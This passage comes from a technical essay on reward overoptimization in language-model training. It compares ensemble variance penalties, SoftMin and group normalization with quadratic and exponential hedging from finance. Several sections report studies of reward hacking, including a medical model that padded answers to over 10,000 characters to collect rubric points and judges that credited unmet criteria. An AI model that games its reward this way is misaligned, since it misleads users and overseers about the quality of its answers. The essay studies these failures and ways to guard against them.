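Further down the table, the policy scores higher and stays closer to the reference policy. Its true quality does not change, because the selected responses are no better than average. This would not happen if the errors had light tails. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t), moving a share δ of the policy's probability to such responses would raise both the average score and the KL divergence by about δt, so a small divergence would produce only a small gain.

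Kwa and colleagues prove the general result that, with heavy-tailed error, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy while being no more useful than it. The proof does not show that training would find these policies. With light-tailed error that is independent of quality, relaxing the KL penalty can instead raise true quality without limit. They also searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found tails consistent with light-tailed error. Heavy-tailed error could therefore be a danger with future sources of reward, but their measurements do not show that it explains today's overoptimization.

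A quadratic penalty on the policy, such as the average squared relative change in each response's probability, would work better here than KL divergence. In the middle row, this penalty is about a trillion, while the KL divergence is 0.041. The rise in the average score cannot exceed the square root of the product of this penalty and the variance of the scores under the reference policy. This limit requires a finite variance, and the variance would be infinite if the chance of an error above t fell only as 1/t².

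The variance penalty across reward models can also offset a heavy-tailed error, provided only one model makes it. Suppose five models agree on a response except that one overrates it by d points. Averaging the models raises the response's score by d/5, which has no upper limit. With λ = 0.5, the penalized score changes by 0.2d − 0.08d², which is negative once d exceeds 2.5. Under the monotone version, the error adds at most 0.125 points, however large it is. This version protects nearly as well against a large overestimate, without ranking the response below one that no model prefers.

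The monotone criterion also helps with heavy-tailed gains. The ordinary variance penalty requires a finite variance, but Černý and colleagues can drop this requirement for gains because the investor discards the excess before calculating the variance. Their condition on losses is stricter, since an investor cannot discard a loss. For assets with independent returns, they find that the best strategy takes less risk as wealth approaches a ceiling and none once wealth has passed it.

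### When the quadratic problem has no answer

Quadratic criteria can also fail in a more basic way. Suppose a price rises by either 1 or 2, with equal probability. Anyone can profit without risk by buying the asset. But the mean-variance investor treats it as just an asset with a Sharpe ratio of 3 and, with λ = 0.5, buys only six units, while the monotone investor would buy without limit. The adjusted probabilities of the two price rises are 2 and −1.

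If the price were certain to rise by exactly 1, the mean-variance problem would have no solution either. A trader could start with nothing and finish with exactly 1, so L, the smallest achievable value of E[(1 − gains)²], would be zero and the best Sharpe ratio infinite. Černý and Czichowsky show that the law of one price is the only assumption the framework needs to avoid this. The law says that portfolios with the same final value must have the same initial price. It is weaker than a ban on riskless profit, since it holds in the market where the price rises by either 1 or 2. It fails when the rise is certain to be 1, because a portfolio that costs nothing then pays the same as 1 in cash.

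In continuous time, L must also stay above zero just before any time that traders can predict. Černý and Czichowsky construct a continuous price that violates this condition. The price drifts ever more steeply toward zero as a known date approaches, unless the decline stops at a random earlier time. The longer the decline continues, the more likely the price is to reach zero. By waiting longer before shorting, a trader with no initial capital can come as close as desired to a payoff of 1 if the price reaches zero and 0 otherwise. No strategy achieves that payoff exactly, so every hedge of it can be improved. An optimal hedge may therefore not exist even when prices are continuous. The theorem of Delbaen and Schachermayer does not apply here because no strictly positive weights remove the drift.

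An ensemble of reward models can easily violate the law of one price if the penalty applies to the policy's average score. Suppose two models both score response A at 0, while the first scores B at 3 and C at 0, and the second scores B at 0 and C at 3. Moving a third of the policy's probability from A to B and another third from A to C raises its average score by 1 under both models. The variance of the improvement is zero, so the penalty doesn't discourage the change at any λ, even though the two models' scores for B and C differ sharply. A covariance matrix estimated from ten reward models has the same problem. Only the KL penalty and the requirement that probabilities not be negative then limit how far the policy moves.

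## A penalty across many reward signals at once

Raising one of a response's scores can lower its overall value under a variance penalty, but never under RVPO's exponential rule. Montero and colleagues compared the two rules by training language models with each. The scores they combine measure different goals, so the variance reflects unevenness across goals, not uncertainty about any one of them.

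### Scoring a response against its group

PPO usually trains a second network to predict how much reward the policy will earn, whereas GRPO uses the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. GRPO computes each response's advantage by subtracting this average from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

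When there are several goals, the simplest approach is to add up the rewards before normalizing. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that this can hide how much better one response is than another. Suppose two responses each face two pass-or-fail checks. If one fails both and the other passes one, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second response passes both, the advantages are the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. Their method, GDPO, normalizes each check separately and then adds the results, so passing both earns an advantage of 1.41 rather than 0.71.

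Separate normalization also stops the reward with the widest range from dominating. In one of their tasks, the reward for calling software tools correctly runs from −3 to 3, while the reward for correct formatting is 0 or 1. Even criteria with the same range and weight can have unequal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) finds that the gap between a judge's scores for responses that meet a criterion and responses that don't can be wider for one criterion than for another, even when the judge is right about both.

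But normalization removes deliberate differences too. Multiplying a reward by five before normalization doesn't change its normalized score. Montero and colleagues applied their rubrics' importance weights before normalization, so the weights had no effect. If every response fails a check, the normalized scores don't show the failure, because each response gets a zero, just as it would if they had all passed.

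### From the average to the minimum

GDPO in effect averages a response's normalized scores, so a high score on one goal can cancel a failure on another. Montero and colleagues call this constraint neglect. Their explicit penalty is the familiar

mean − λ × variance,

with both terms taken across the goals for a single response. Their preferred alternative, SoftMin, is

−(1/k) × log[average of exp(−k × normalized score)].

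Low scores have the largest exponentials, so they count most. As k approaches zero, SoftMin approaches the mean, and as k grows, it approaches the lowest score.

To see the connection with variance, write each score as the mean plus a deviation d. If kd is small, exp(−kd) is about 1 − kd + k²d²/2. The deviations average zero, so the average of these terms is 1 + k² × variance/2, and its logarithm is about k² × variance/2. Multiplying by −1/k and adding back the mean gives

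SoftMin ≈ mean − (k/2) × variance.

Setting k to 2 therefore corresponds to λ = 1. The table applies both rules to invented scores.

| Normalized scores on two goals | Mean | Explicit penalty, λ = 1 | SoftMin, k = 2 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 and 0.2 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.2 |
| −2 and 2 | 0 | −4 | −1.65 | −2 |
| 0 and 3 | 1.5 | −0.75 | 0.35 | 0 |

The rules agree in the second row but not in the third, where the explicit penalty gives the response a value below its worst score. Normalized scores typically differ from zero by about 1, so the approximation will often be poor in training.

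The response in the last row matches the first on one goal and beats it on the other, yet the explicit penalty ranks it lower. SoftMin cannot rank such a response lower, because raising any score shrinks its exponential, which lowers the average inside the logarithm and raises the result.

SoftMin also limits how far good scores can make up for a bad one. With M goals, its value is never more than log(M)/k above the lowest score. For 17 goals, that bound is 1.4 points with k = 2, but 5.7 points with k = 0.5, which is too loose to limit much.

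### Punishing the only success

Group training can easily trigger the explicit penalty's fault. Suppose a judge checks 16 responses against ten criteria. The responses tie on nine, and only one response satisfies the tenth. On the tenth criterion, that response has a normalized score of 3.75 and each of the others has −0.25.

| Rule | Successful response | Each other response |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.38 | −0.03 |
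| Explicit penalty, λ = 1 | −0.89 | −0.03 |
| SoftMin, k = 2 | 0.05 | −0.03 |

Under the explicit penalty, training would make the only successful response less likely. The same reversal occurs in this example whenever four or fewer of the 16 responses succeed. SoftMin still ranks success above failure, but it shrinks the gap between them from 0.40 to 0.08.

If 15 responses satisfy the tenth criterion and one fails, the failing response scores −2.60 under SoftMin and −0.38 under the mean. SoftMin therefore penalizes a rare failure far more than it rewards a rare success. With pass-or-fail criteria, the lowest normalized scores come from failing a criterion that most of the group satisfied. This differs from the description by Montero and colleagues, who say SoftMin gives more weight to difficult goals because the policy should score lowest on whatever it finds hardest.

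### Five seeds on HealthBench

In the main experiment, Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on 20,000 medical prompts. Each prompt had 5 to 17 criteria, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response satisfied them. SoftMin's k rose from 0.5 to 2 over 300 training steps, while λ stayed at 1. The team then tested the models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with separate rubrics.

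The table gives the average final score over five random seeds. The numbers in parentheses are from single runs in the paper's first version and show roughly how far one run can be from the average.

| Model size | Plain averaging (GDPO) | Explicit penalty | SoftMin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.111 (0.117) | 0.023 (0.011) | 0.154 (0.147) |
| 7 billion | 0.022 (0.026) | 0.160 (0.178) | 0.152 (0.204) |
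| 14 billion | 0.042 (0.000) | 0.153 (0.163) | 0.217 (0.236) |

SoftMin was the only rule that did not collapse at any of the three model sizes. Plain averaging collapsed in the two larger models, and the explicit penalty collapsed in the smallest. At 7 billion parameters, the explicit penalty finished 0.008 ahead of SoftMin, but that difference is much smaller than the gap between SoftMin's single run and its average.

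The penalty tends to lower the reward for improvements at every model size, yet it did well at 7 billion parameters, so this fault alone does not explain the collapse at 3 billion. The schedules also differed. A constant λ of 1 corresponds to starting SoftMin at k = 2, but SoftMin started at k = 0.5. When Montero and colleagues started it at k = 1 in a single run at 7 billion parameters, the final score was zero. A monotone rule can evidently collapse too if it is strict early on, so a fair test would strengthen both penalties gradually.

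They also chose k and λ using HealthBench scores at 7 billion parameters, and reported their results on the same benchmark. This probably favors both penalties over plain averaging at that size, since averaging has no such setting to tune. The results at the other two sizes are a better test, although they cover the same medical domain.

Most of the differences in the single runs appeared late in training. At 3 billion parameters, the best checkpoints scored 0.192 with plain averaging, 0.189 with SoftMin and 0.184 with the explicit penalty, so a developer who stopped training at those checkpoints would have had little reason to prefer any of the methods. At 14 billion, SoftMin's best checkpoint scored 0.261, clearly ahead of averaging at 0.215. The hard minimum, which uses only the lowest score, reached 0.191 at 7 billion and then fell to zero. Montero and colleagues suggest that training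 oscillates as the lowest-scoring criterion changes.

At its best checkpoint in the 7-billion run, SoftMin did improve weak areas at the expense of strong ones. Compared with averaging, it raised completeness from 11.1% to 15.2% and accuracy from 30.0% to 33.3%, but lowered communication quality from 47.0% to 45.1%.

### Other ways to stop a good score hiding a failure

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives independent evidence that adding up criteria causes harm. After a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on a weighted sum of medical criteria, its score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on physician-written criteria about whether the answer got the main decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Mentioning things earned easy points, and the model's answers became four times as long. When told that a baby had a fever, it wrote more than 10,000 characters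 and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

Shortening the answers barely helped. Changing how the criteria were combined, without rewording them, helped more. Grouping the criteria so that a group counted only when every criterion in it held raised the score to 34.9. Having the judge read the whole list and give one overall score raised it to 36.7. Both scores are still far below the untrained model's.

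A single overall score also did well in the first version of the RVPO experiments. With the 14-billion-parameter model it ended at 0.234, compared with 0.236 for SoftMin, though with the 3-billion-parameter model it reached only 0.072. So a penalty on unevenness is one of several remedies and not obviously the best.

Liu and colleagues tested another method, taken from earlier work, for cases where one goal clearly comes first. They found that giving a difficult goal a larger weight often failed because the policy kept optimizing for an easier one. It worked better to give no credit for the easier goal until the difficult one reached a set threshold. The developer has to decide which goal has priority, but SoftMin can't determine that either.

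### Tool calling and a corrupted signal

With only two goals, the choice of rule made little difference to the finished model. Montero and colleagues trained models to call software tools, rewarding correct calls and correct formatting, and tested them on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. At 1.5 billion parameters, averaging and SoftMin both scored 71.9% and the explicit penalty scored 71.3%. At 3 billion, averaging scored 80.7%, SoftMin 80.4% and the explicit penalty 81.4%. Each score is an average over five runs, with a standard deviation between runs of about 0.4 points, so the explicit penalty may have had a small advantage at the larger size. SoftMin's main benefit was that the policy learned the required format sooner.

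A rule that gives more weight to low scores may also give more weight to bad measurements. To test this, Montero and colleagues corrupted one signal at random in the 3-billion medical setup. The corrupted signal received 1.19 times an equal share of the weight under SoftMin and 2.10 times under the hard minimum. Multiplying its normalized score by 0.2 reduced these to 0.83 and 0.30, though this requires knowing which signal is unreliable. The researchers detected no harm to the trained model, but caution that the test was too small to rule it out.

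The corruption was independent for each response, so the policy could not learn to exploit it. Overoptimization comes from errors that depend on some feature of the response, and Montero and colleagues acknowledge that the test therefore leaves these out.

### Uneven is not the same as uncertain

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the true reward plus a bias plus random noise. The variance of scores across several goals therefore mixes real differences in quality with differences in the errors. Two invented cases, without normalization, show how much the unevenness of the scores can differ from their error.

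| Response | True quality on three goals | Judge's scores | Variance across goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven, measured correctly | 8, 8, 2 | 8, 8, 2 | 8 |
| Even, badly overrated | 2, 2, 2 | 8, 8, 8 | 0 |

The penalty falls entirely on the first response, about which there is no doubt. If the 2 is for safety, that response may deserve a lower score, but because safety matters rather than because the 2 is uncertain.

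The second case is a practical danger. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, which Montero and colleagues also used. At regular intervals, they had three stronger models check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied. In the medical domain, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. In about a third of the wrongly credited cases across all their experiments, the criterion required two things and the response supplied only one.

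If the judge wrongly passes a policy on every criterion, the policy's scores are all equal, so neither SoftMin nor the explicit penalty would penalize it. Mahmoud and colleagues' model also peaked on HealthBench and then lost a quarter of its gain, while a model trained with a stronger judge and the same weighted average of criteria kept improving. Some of the late decline in the RVPO experiments may therefore come from the judge's mistakes, which a different way of combining the scores would not correct.

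To penalize uncertainty here, a developer would need several judges. The developer could combine each judge's scores across the goals, then penalize the variation between judges in that combined score. In the table, the first response would receive no penalty if the judges all measured it correctly. The second would receive one only if some of them detected that it was bad. Reward model ensembles have the same weakness.

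The arithmetic does carry over to ensembles. SoftMin works just as well on five models' scores for one goal, once they share a zero point and a scale, and in RVPO it added less than 1% to training time. The experience with k also suggests starting with a weak penalty. But an uncertainty penalty depends on reward models disagreeing more when they are wrong, and RVPO provides no evidence on whether they do.

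### The same formula for a trader

Economists often describe a cautious trader by exponential utility, which gives final wealth w a value of −exp(−αw), where α measures risk aversion. The trader's certainty equivalent is then the entropic formula that Hahami and colleagues derived, with α in place of 1/β:

−(1/α) × log E[exp(−α × wealth)].

This is SoftMin with α in place of k and an average over possible outcomes in place of an average over goals. It has the same expansion, mean − (α/2) × variance. In *Model Risk Analysis for Entropic Hedging Strategies*, McCloud (2026) uses the formula to price claims in incomplete markets and notes that its penalties reduce to variances for small positions, as in quadratic hedging.

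A trader's weights are probabilities, but a rubric's weights depend on how somebody wrote the list of criteria. Splitting one criterion into two changes the weights, as splitting an environment does in V-REx, even though what people want hasn't changed.

Under exponential utility, the price of a claim is the amount that would make a seller indifferent between selling it and not selling it, with the best available trading in either case. *Dynamic exponential utility indifference valuation* (Mania and Schweizer, 2005) shows that this price never falls when the claim's payments rise, and that it stays within the range that rules out riskless profit. Quadratic hedging lacked both properties in the case of the lottery ticket, which paid 1 after a large price rise but had a price of −0.023.

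For a very small number of tickets, the exponential price is the average payment under adjusted probabilities, found by multiplying each outcome's true probability by exp(−θ × price move) and rescaling so they sum to one. Here θ is about 0.37, the value that removes the drift. The adjusted probability of the large rise is then 0.0028, so the ticket costs 0.0028. The adjusted probabilities are never negative, because an exponential is always positive. Of all probabilities that remove the drift, they have the smallest KL divergence from the true ones.

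As risk aversion grows, the price rises toward the cost of covering the claim in every outcome, which for the ticket is 1/11. This limit is the trader's version of the hard minimum. Mania and Schweizer prove that as risk aversion falls to zero, the hedge approaches Föllmer and Sondermann's risk-minimizing strategy, calculated under the adjusted probabilities. Their proof is for markets without jumps, and *Bounded solutions to backward SDE's with jumps for utility optimization* obtains a similar limit for markets with jumps. Kallsen and Rheinlander (2011), in *Asymptotic utility-based pricing and hedging for exponential utility*, show that a quadratic hedging problem under the same probabilities also gives the first correction for small risk aversion. Quadratic hedging therefore approximates exponential utility well when little is at stake.

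When more is at stake, exponential utility can be much harsher than a variance penalty. Suppose a trader owes the square of a normally distributed price move with mean 0 and variance 1. The debt has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. If α is 0.4, the variance approximation equates the debt to a certain loss of 1.4, while the exact formula gives 2.0. At α = 0.5 the exact loss becomes infinite, because the penalty on large moves grows as fast as their probability falls. SoftMin can't become infinite in this way, since a rubric has a finite number of criteria and the result never falls below the lowest score.

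## What a trader has that a training run lacks

A trader and a language model can maximize the same formula and still face different problems, because hedging theory also makes assumptions about what the trader can see and do. The table compares those assumptions with the conditions of a training run.

| In a market | In training | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The claim's payoff becomes known on a fixed date. | True quality usually stays unknown. | Nobody can compute the squared error. |
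| Holdings can be negative. | Probabilities cannot fall below zero and must sum to one. | The policy can drop an overrated response but cannot bet against it. |
| Prices do not react to the trader. | Training favors responses whose scores are too high. | Errors that average zero overall do not average zero on the chosen responses. |
| One owner receives every gain and loss. | Different people receive different answers. | A good answer may not make up for a harmful one. |
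| The trader adjusts the hedge as news arrives. | The reward model usually scores a finished answer once. | Time inconsistency matters mainly for long tasks and repeated training. |
| A new asset can reduce the unhedgeable part. | New labels can reduce the uncertainty. | The developer buys information, not protection. |

### A payoff that stays hidden

An airline can calculate its average squared hedging error once its fuel bills arrive. The closest counterpart in training is the average squared gap between a response's score and its true quality. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory of response selection on this average squared error, taken over the reference policy's responses, and treats its value as given. A developer can calculate this error when a proof checker or software tests settle whether a response is right. For most advice and writing,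 the developer can only estimate it from noisy human judgments, and so has no observed error to tune λ against.

Business decisions fall in between. James Smith and Robert Winkler wrote in 2006 that the true value of a chosen option is "typically never revealed" (reproduced in Ben-Haim, *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, 2019). But a company does see how its project turned out, and that outcome is one noisy draw around the true value.

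### Positions that stop at zero

In Černý and Kallsen's theory, a trader can combine positions freely, including negative ones. A policy can do something similar by lowering a response's probability, but not below zero.

Suppose the reference policy gives a short answer 99% of the time and a rambling one 1% of the time. Training produces a third answer that is long but well organized. Two reward models give the same long answer different scores.

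| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0 | 0 |
| Rambling answer | 2 | −2 |
| Organized answer | 3 | −1 |

The organized answer beats the rambling one by a point under both models. A trader could buy 0.1 units of the organized answer, sell short 0.1 units of the rambling one, and gain 0.1 whichever model is right. A policy can't lower a response's probability below zero, so if it moves ten percentage points to the organized answer, it can take only one from the rambling answer and must take the other nine from the short answer. Its average score rises by 0.28 under Model 1 and falls by 0.08 under Model 2. This limit is likely to apply where a hedge would be useful, because training often favors responses that the reference policy rarely wrote, and similar responses that could offset their risk are usually rare too.

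The limit also changes the solution to a quadratic problem. Instead of KL divergence, Huang and colleagues penalize half the average squared relative change in each response's probability. If probabilities could be negative, the best policy would be

new probability / reference probability = 1 + (score − average score)/β.

For three equally likely responses with scores of 0, 2 and 4, and β at 1, this gives probabilities of −1/3, 1/3 and 1. A trader would read the first as a short position. The actual solution sets the negative value to zero and adjusts the rest to sum to one, which gives 0, 1/6 and 5/6. The average score is 3.67, compared with 4.67 if short positions were possible.

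The restriction does have the benefit of capping losses, which have no upper limit for a short seller. A policy's average quality can never fall below that of its worst response.

### The optimizer's curse

Standard quadratic hedging assumes that buying an asset doesn't affect how its price moves, although large traders do move prices. Similarly, choosing a response doesn't change its score. But it does change the average error among the chosen responses, because a response is more likely to be chosen if its score is too high.

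Suppose 100 responses are equally good, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The highest score is then too high by 2.51 on average, according to the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. With ten responses the figure is 1.54, and with three it is 0.85. Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse.

It does not depend on the responses being equally good. The chosen response has at least as high a score as the truly best one, and at most as high a quality. Therefore

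score of chosen − quality of chosen ≥ score of best − quality of best.

The right-hand side averages zero if the scores are unbiased, so the left-hand side averages zero or more. The curse weakens as true quality varies more. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options whose true values are equally spaced. The average overrating falls from 0.85 with no spacing to 0.54 with a spacing of 1 and 0.21 with a spacing of 2. The original paper gave the last two figures as 0.22 and 0.05, which greatly understated the problem.

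Errors shared by all the responses to a prompt also weaken the curse, because they don't change which response scores highest. This correlation across responses differs from correlation across reward models, where averaging the models cannot remove the errors they share.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026) describes the problem as an overly optimistic estimate of a choice's value, but the choice itself may still be good. If the errors are independent and normal with equal variance, the response with the highest score still has the highest expected true quality, and choosing from more responses never lowers average true quality. Overoptimization, where true quality falls, therefore requires some other condition, such as larger errors on some responses than on others.

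Whether a variance penalty helps depends on whether the error variance differs between responses. If every score has the same error variance, the penalty subtracts the same amount from each. With λ at 0.5, the top-scoring response among the 100 is overrated by 2.0 instead of 2.5, but it is still the same response. Training with a KL penalty also produces the same policy, because subtracting a constant from every score for a prompt doesn't change which policy is best.

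The result is different when the variances are unequal. Suppose the true quality of the 100 responses has a standard deviation of 1. The table compares choosing by score alone with choosing by score minus the variance of its error (λ = 1). Overrating is the unpenalized score minus true quality.

| Standard deviation of the errors | Rule | True quality of the choice | Overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
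| 1 for all 100 | Score alone | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 for all 100 | Variance penalty | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 for half, 3 for half | Score alone | 0.7 | 6.4 |
| 1 for half, 3 for half | Variance penalty | 1.6 | 1.7 |

In the third row, the winner nearly always comes from the half with noisy scores, where a high score is weak evidence of quality. The penalty shifts the choice to the other half and more than doubles the winner's quality. This result assumes the developer knows each error variance. An ensemble's disagreement is a poor substitute for those variances if its members make the same mistakes.

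Smith and Winkler recommend a different correction, which *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains. It combines each score with a prior belief about how quality varies. If true quality has mean m and variance τ², and a score's error has variance σ², the best estimate is

m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (score − m).

A variance penalty gives the same answer only if λ equals (score − m)/(τ² + σ²), so no single λ is right for every response. With τ at 1 and a score 3 points above the mean, the right λ is 1.5 when σ is 1 and 0.3 when σ is 3. The right λ is negative for a score below the mean, because an uncertain low score is probably too low.

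The Bayesian correction affects training even when all the variances are equal. If τ and σ are both 1, it halves every score's distance from the mean m, which has the same effect on the policy as doubling β. But m and τ² are hard to find because they describe true quality, which the developer doesn't observe.

### When the policy changes the error

The examples above gave each response a fixed error variance. During training, the policy moves to responses unlike those in the reward model's data, where the errors can be much larger. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case with a single adjustable treatment. A straight-line model predicts past outcomes as accurately as one likes, but optimizing its predictions selects the largest treatment, whose true outcome is zero. Neither random assignment in the past data nor using separate samples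 to fit and evaluate the model prevents this, because the model is accurate on average over past treatments and optimization picks the one point where it fails.

Huang and colleagues show the same tension in best-of-n sampling. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the upper limit they prove on the loss relative to a good policy is

coverage number/n + √n × typical score error.

The coverage number measures how rarely the reference policy produces the good policy's responses. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that they include a good response, which shrinks the first term, but also that they include a badly overrated one, which increases the second. If the typical error is 0.01, raising the number of samples n from 100 to 10,000 raises the second term from 0.1 to 1. In some constructed problems, the loss actually grows with √n.

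Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that, as n increases, true reward either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once, so it can rise and then fall, but it can also rise throughout. Their remedy, which they call hedging, is to select less aggressively by stopping at the n where true reward peaks. It involves no offsetting position. Finding that n requires some responses with known true rewards, so the remedy needs the information that a trader gets when a claim matures.

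### Losses that nothing offsets

A good answer to one user does not make up for a harmful answer to another, so a penalty on the policy's average can miss severe harm entirely. Suppose a policy change makes 999 answers better by 1 point and one answer worse by 500. The average rises by about half a point, and a penalty on the variance of that average across reward models would be zero if every model gave these same scores. Zhang and colleagues prove that penalizing the policy as a whole is less conservative than penalizing each response. That leniency helps when errors can offset one another, but it is inappropriate for severe harm. A separate limit on dangerous responses would suit such cases better than a larger λ.

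### Plans that change halfway

A variance penalty leads a trader to abandon the original plan when news arrives between decisions. This can't happen when a fixed ensemble scores an answer once, because there are no later decisions for news to change. But an agent that works for hours may learn partway through what its user wants, so it could abandon its plan as the trader does.

Suppose two equally credible reward models score the first half of the agent's work, one at 0 and the other at 2. The user will then reveal which model is right, and the agent can then add an improvement worth 0.5 under either one. With λ = 1, the two obvious plans compare as follows.

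| Plan | Total if Model 1 is right | Total if Model 2 is right | Mean | Variance | Penalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always add the improvement | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Add it only if Model 1 is right | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

Before the user replies, the penalty favors a plan to withhold a free improvement if things go well, because withholding it narrows the gap between the two totals. Once the user has replied, no uncertainty remains, and adding the improvement is always the best choice. Under the monotone version of the penalty, both plans have a value of 0.75, so there is no reason to withhold the improvement.

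Repeated training creates a similar sequence of decisions, with a further problem: errors from one round can carry over into the next. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies a system that repeatedly proposes changes to itself and keeps the one that measures best. The measured gain overstates the true gain by

(1 − h²) × σ × κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured effects, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws, or 2.51 for 100 proposals. A further term appears if the system reuses the data on which it measured earlier versions.

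Accepting only changes that appear to help overstates their benefit more when most proposals are harmful. A change that lowers quality by 1 point, measured with a standard error of 1 point, will look like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases the measurement is too high by 1.53 points on average, so the harmful change appears to raise quality by about half a point.

Repeated training can also make good responses very unlikely while the average reward rises. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) constructs an example with one prompt, two useful responses and many worthless ones. Training moves probability away from the worthless responses, so expected reward rises steadily. But most of that probability goes to the second-best response, and the probability of the best one falls to the order of exp(−1/(4√ε)), where ε is how close to optimal the final policy must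 be. For ε = 0.0001, that is about one in 70 billion. The policy can eventually recover if training continues. But if the developer uses the policy from the middle of the run as the next reference policy, a policy that always gives the best response would have a KL divergence of about 25 from that reference.

### Buying information

In a market, a new asset improves a hedge if its trading gains are correlated with the remaining hedging error. The closest thing a developer can buy is a human label. A label can show which reward model is closer to the truth before the policy settles on a response, but it doesn't pay out when the policy does badly, as a hedge would.

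Suppose two equally credible reward models score a new response against the usual one. The first scores the new response 3 points higher and the second scores it 2 points lower, so the difference has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 6.25.

| Approach | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Variance penalty with λ = 0.1, which keeps the usual response | 0 |
| Always give the new response | 0.5 |
| Follow one label that is right 75% of the time | 0.875 |
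| Follow a label that is always right | 1.5 |

The penalty avoids a possible loss by giving up a possible gain. Even an unreliable label does better than either fixed choice, and it is useful because of the disagreement that the penalty treats only as a drawback.

Recent experiments suggest that choosing carefully what to label can greatly reduce labeling costs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used uncertainty estimates to decide which responses to label. Models trained on the resulting data matched or outperformed models trained on conventionally chosen data, with as little as one-sixth of the labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) updates a reward model's uncertainty after each comparison, much as a trader's filter updates the probability of a hidden regime. The method needed fewer comparisons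 than other Bayesian approaches, but the tests used simulated control tasks, not language models. *RewardUQ* points out that most studies in this area use only one method of measuring uncertainty, so there is little evidence about which method works best.

Researchers also disagree about which pairs to label. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favors pairs with nearly equal rewards and proves a limit on how many labels its method needs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, comparing two equally good responses gives about 2.4 times as much information about the gap between them as comparing two responses whose rewards are two points apart. Melikidze and colleagues propose two new selection methods that instead favor pairs with large predicted gaps. The goals differ, since near-ties help to estimate the reward precisely, while clear differences give a policy a stronger example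 to learn from. A policy probably learns little from a near-tie on which all the reward models agree, because either response would do.

Like penalizing disagreement, labeling only where models disagree can miss errors that the models share. When Zhang and colleagues tested an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models on Reddit summaries, its disagreement did not rise steadily with the true error, and using five models did not fix this. A developer should therefore also label some of the highest-scoring responses, where the optimizer's curse predicts the largest overestimates, even if the models agree on them.

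A stronger language model can supply the label instead of a person, as *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) proposes. This is cheaper, but the stronger model may share the reward model's mistakes. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) selects labels while the policy is being trained with reinforcement learning. New labels on the current policy's responses address the feedback problem most directly, because they measure the reward model's error on what the policy now produces. But these labels go out of date as the policy changes.

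If no label is available, the policy can decline to answer. If the reward models all give a refusal the same score, refusing would be the riskless asset that training otherwise lacks. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to decide when to refuse. Its method draws a response from one of several policies and is more likely to accept it when the others also give it a high probability. If two policies each put 90% on a different answer and 10% on the other's, the overlap is 20%, and it takes five draws on average to accept one, compared with one draw if the policies are identical. A system could reply "I do not know" after too many failed draws, though Barla and colleagues leave this for future work. This would not help when the policies all give a high probability to the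 same wrong answer.

### A lower bound that needs no market

The best defense of an uncertainty penalty may have nothing to do with hedging. Suppose a developer can calculate, for each response, a lower bound that true quality almost certainly exceeds, and chooses the response with the highest bound. If the bounds all hold, the chosen response is at least as good as its own bound, which is at least as high as the best response's bound. Therefore

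quality of best − quality of chosen ≤ quality of best − lower bound of best.

The loss is at most the amount by which the developer underestimates the best response. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls this a general lesson of optimizing lower bounds. It doesn't matter how badly the reward model overrates other responses, as long as their lower bounds are correct. The argument doesn't require asset prices, a claim or a second position.

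But it does favor penalizing the standard deviation rather than the variance. Suppose a score's error is normal and λ is 0.5. If the error's standard deviation is 4, the variance penalty subtracts 8 points, or two standard deviations, and true quality exceeds the penalized score 98% of the time. If the standard deviation is 1, the penalty subtracts half a standard deviation, and true quality exceeds the penalized score 69% of the time. A penalty of κ standard deviations gives the same confidence in both cases. With 100 responses and independent errors, κ must be about 3.3 to give 95% confidence that all 100 penalized scores are below true quality at once. The standard deviation must also include errors that the reward models share, which disagreement within an ensemble doesn't measure.

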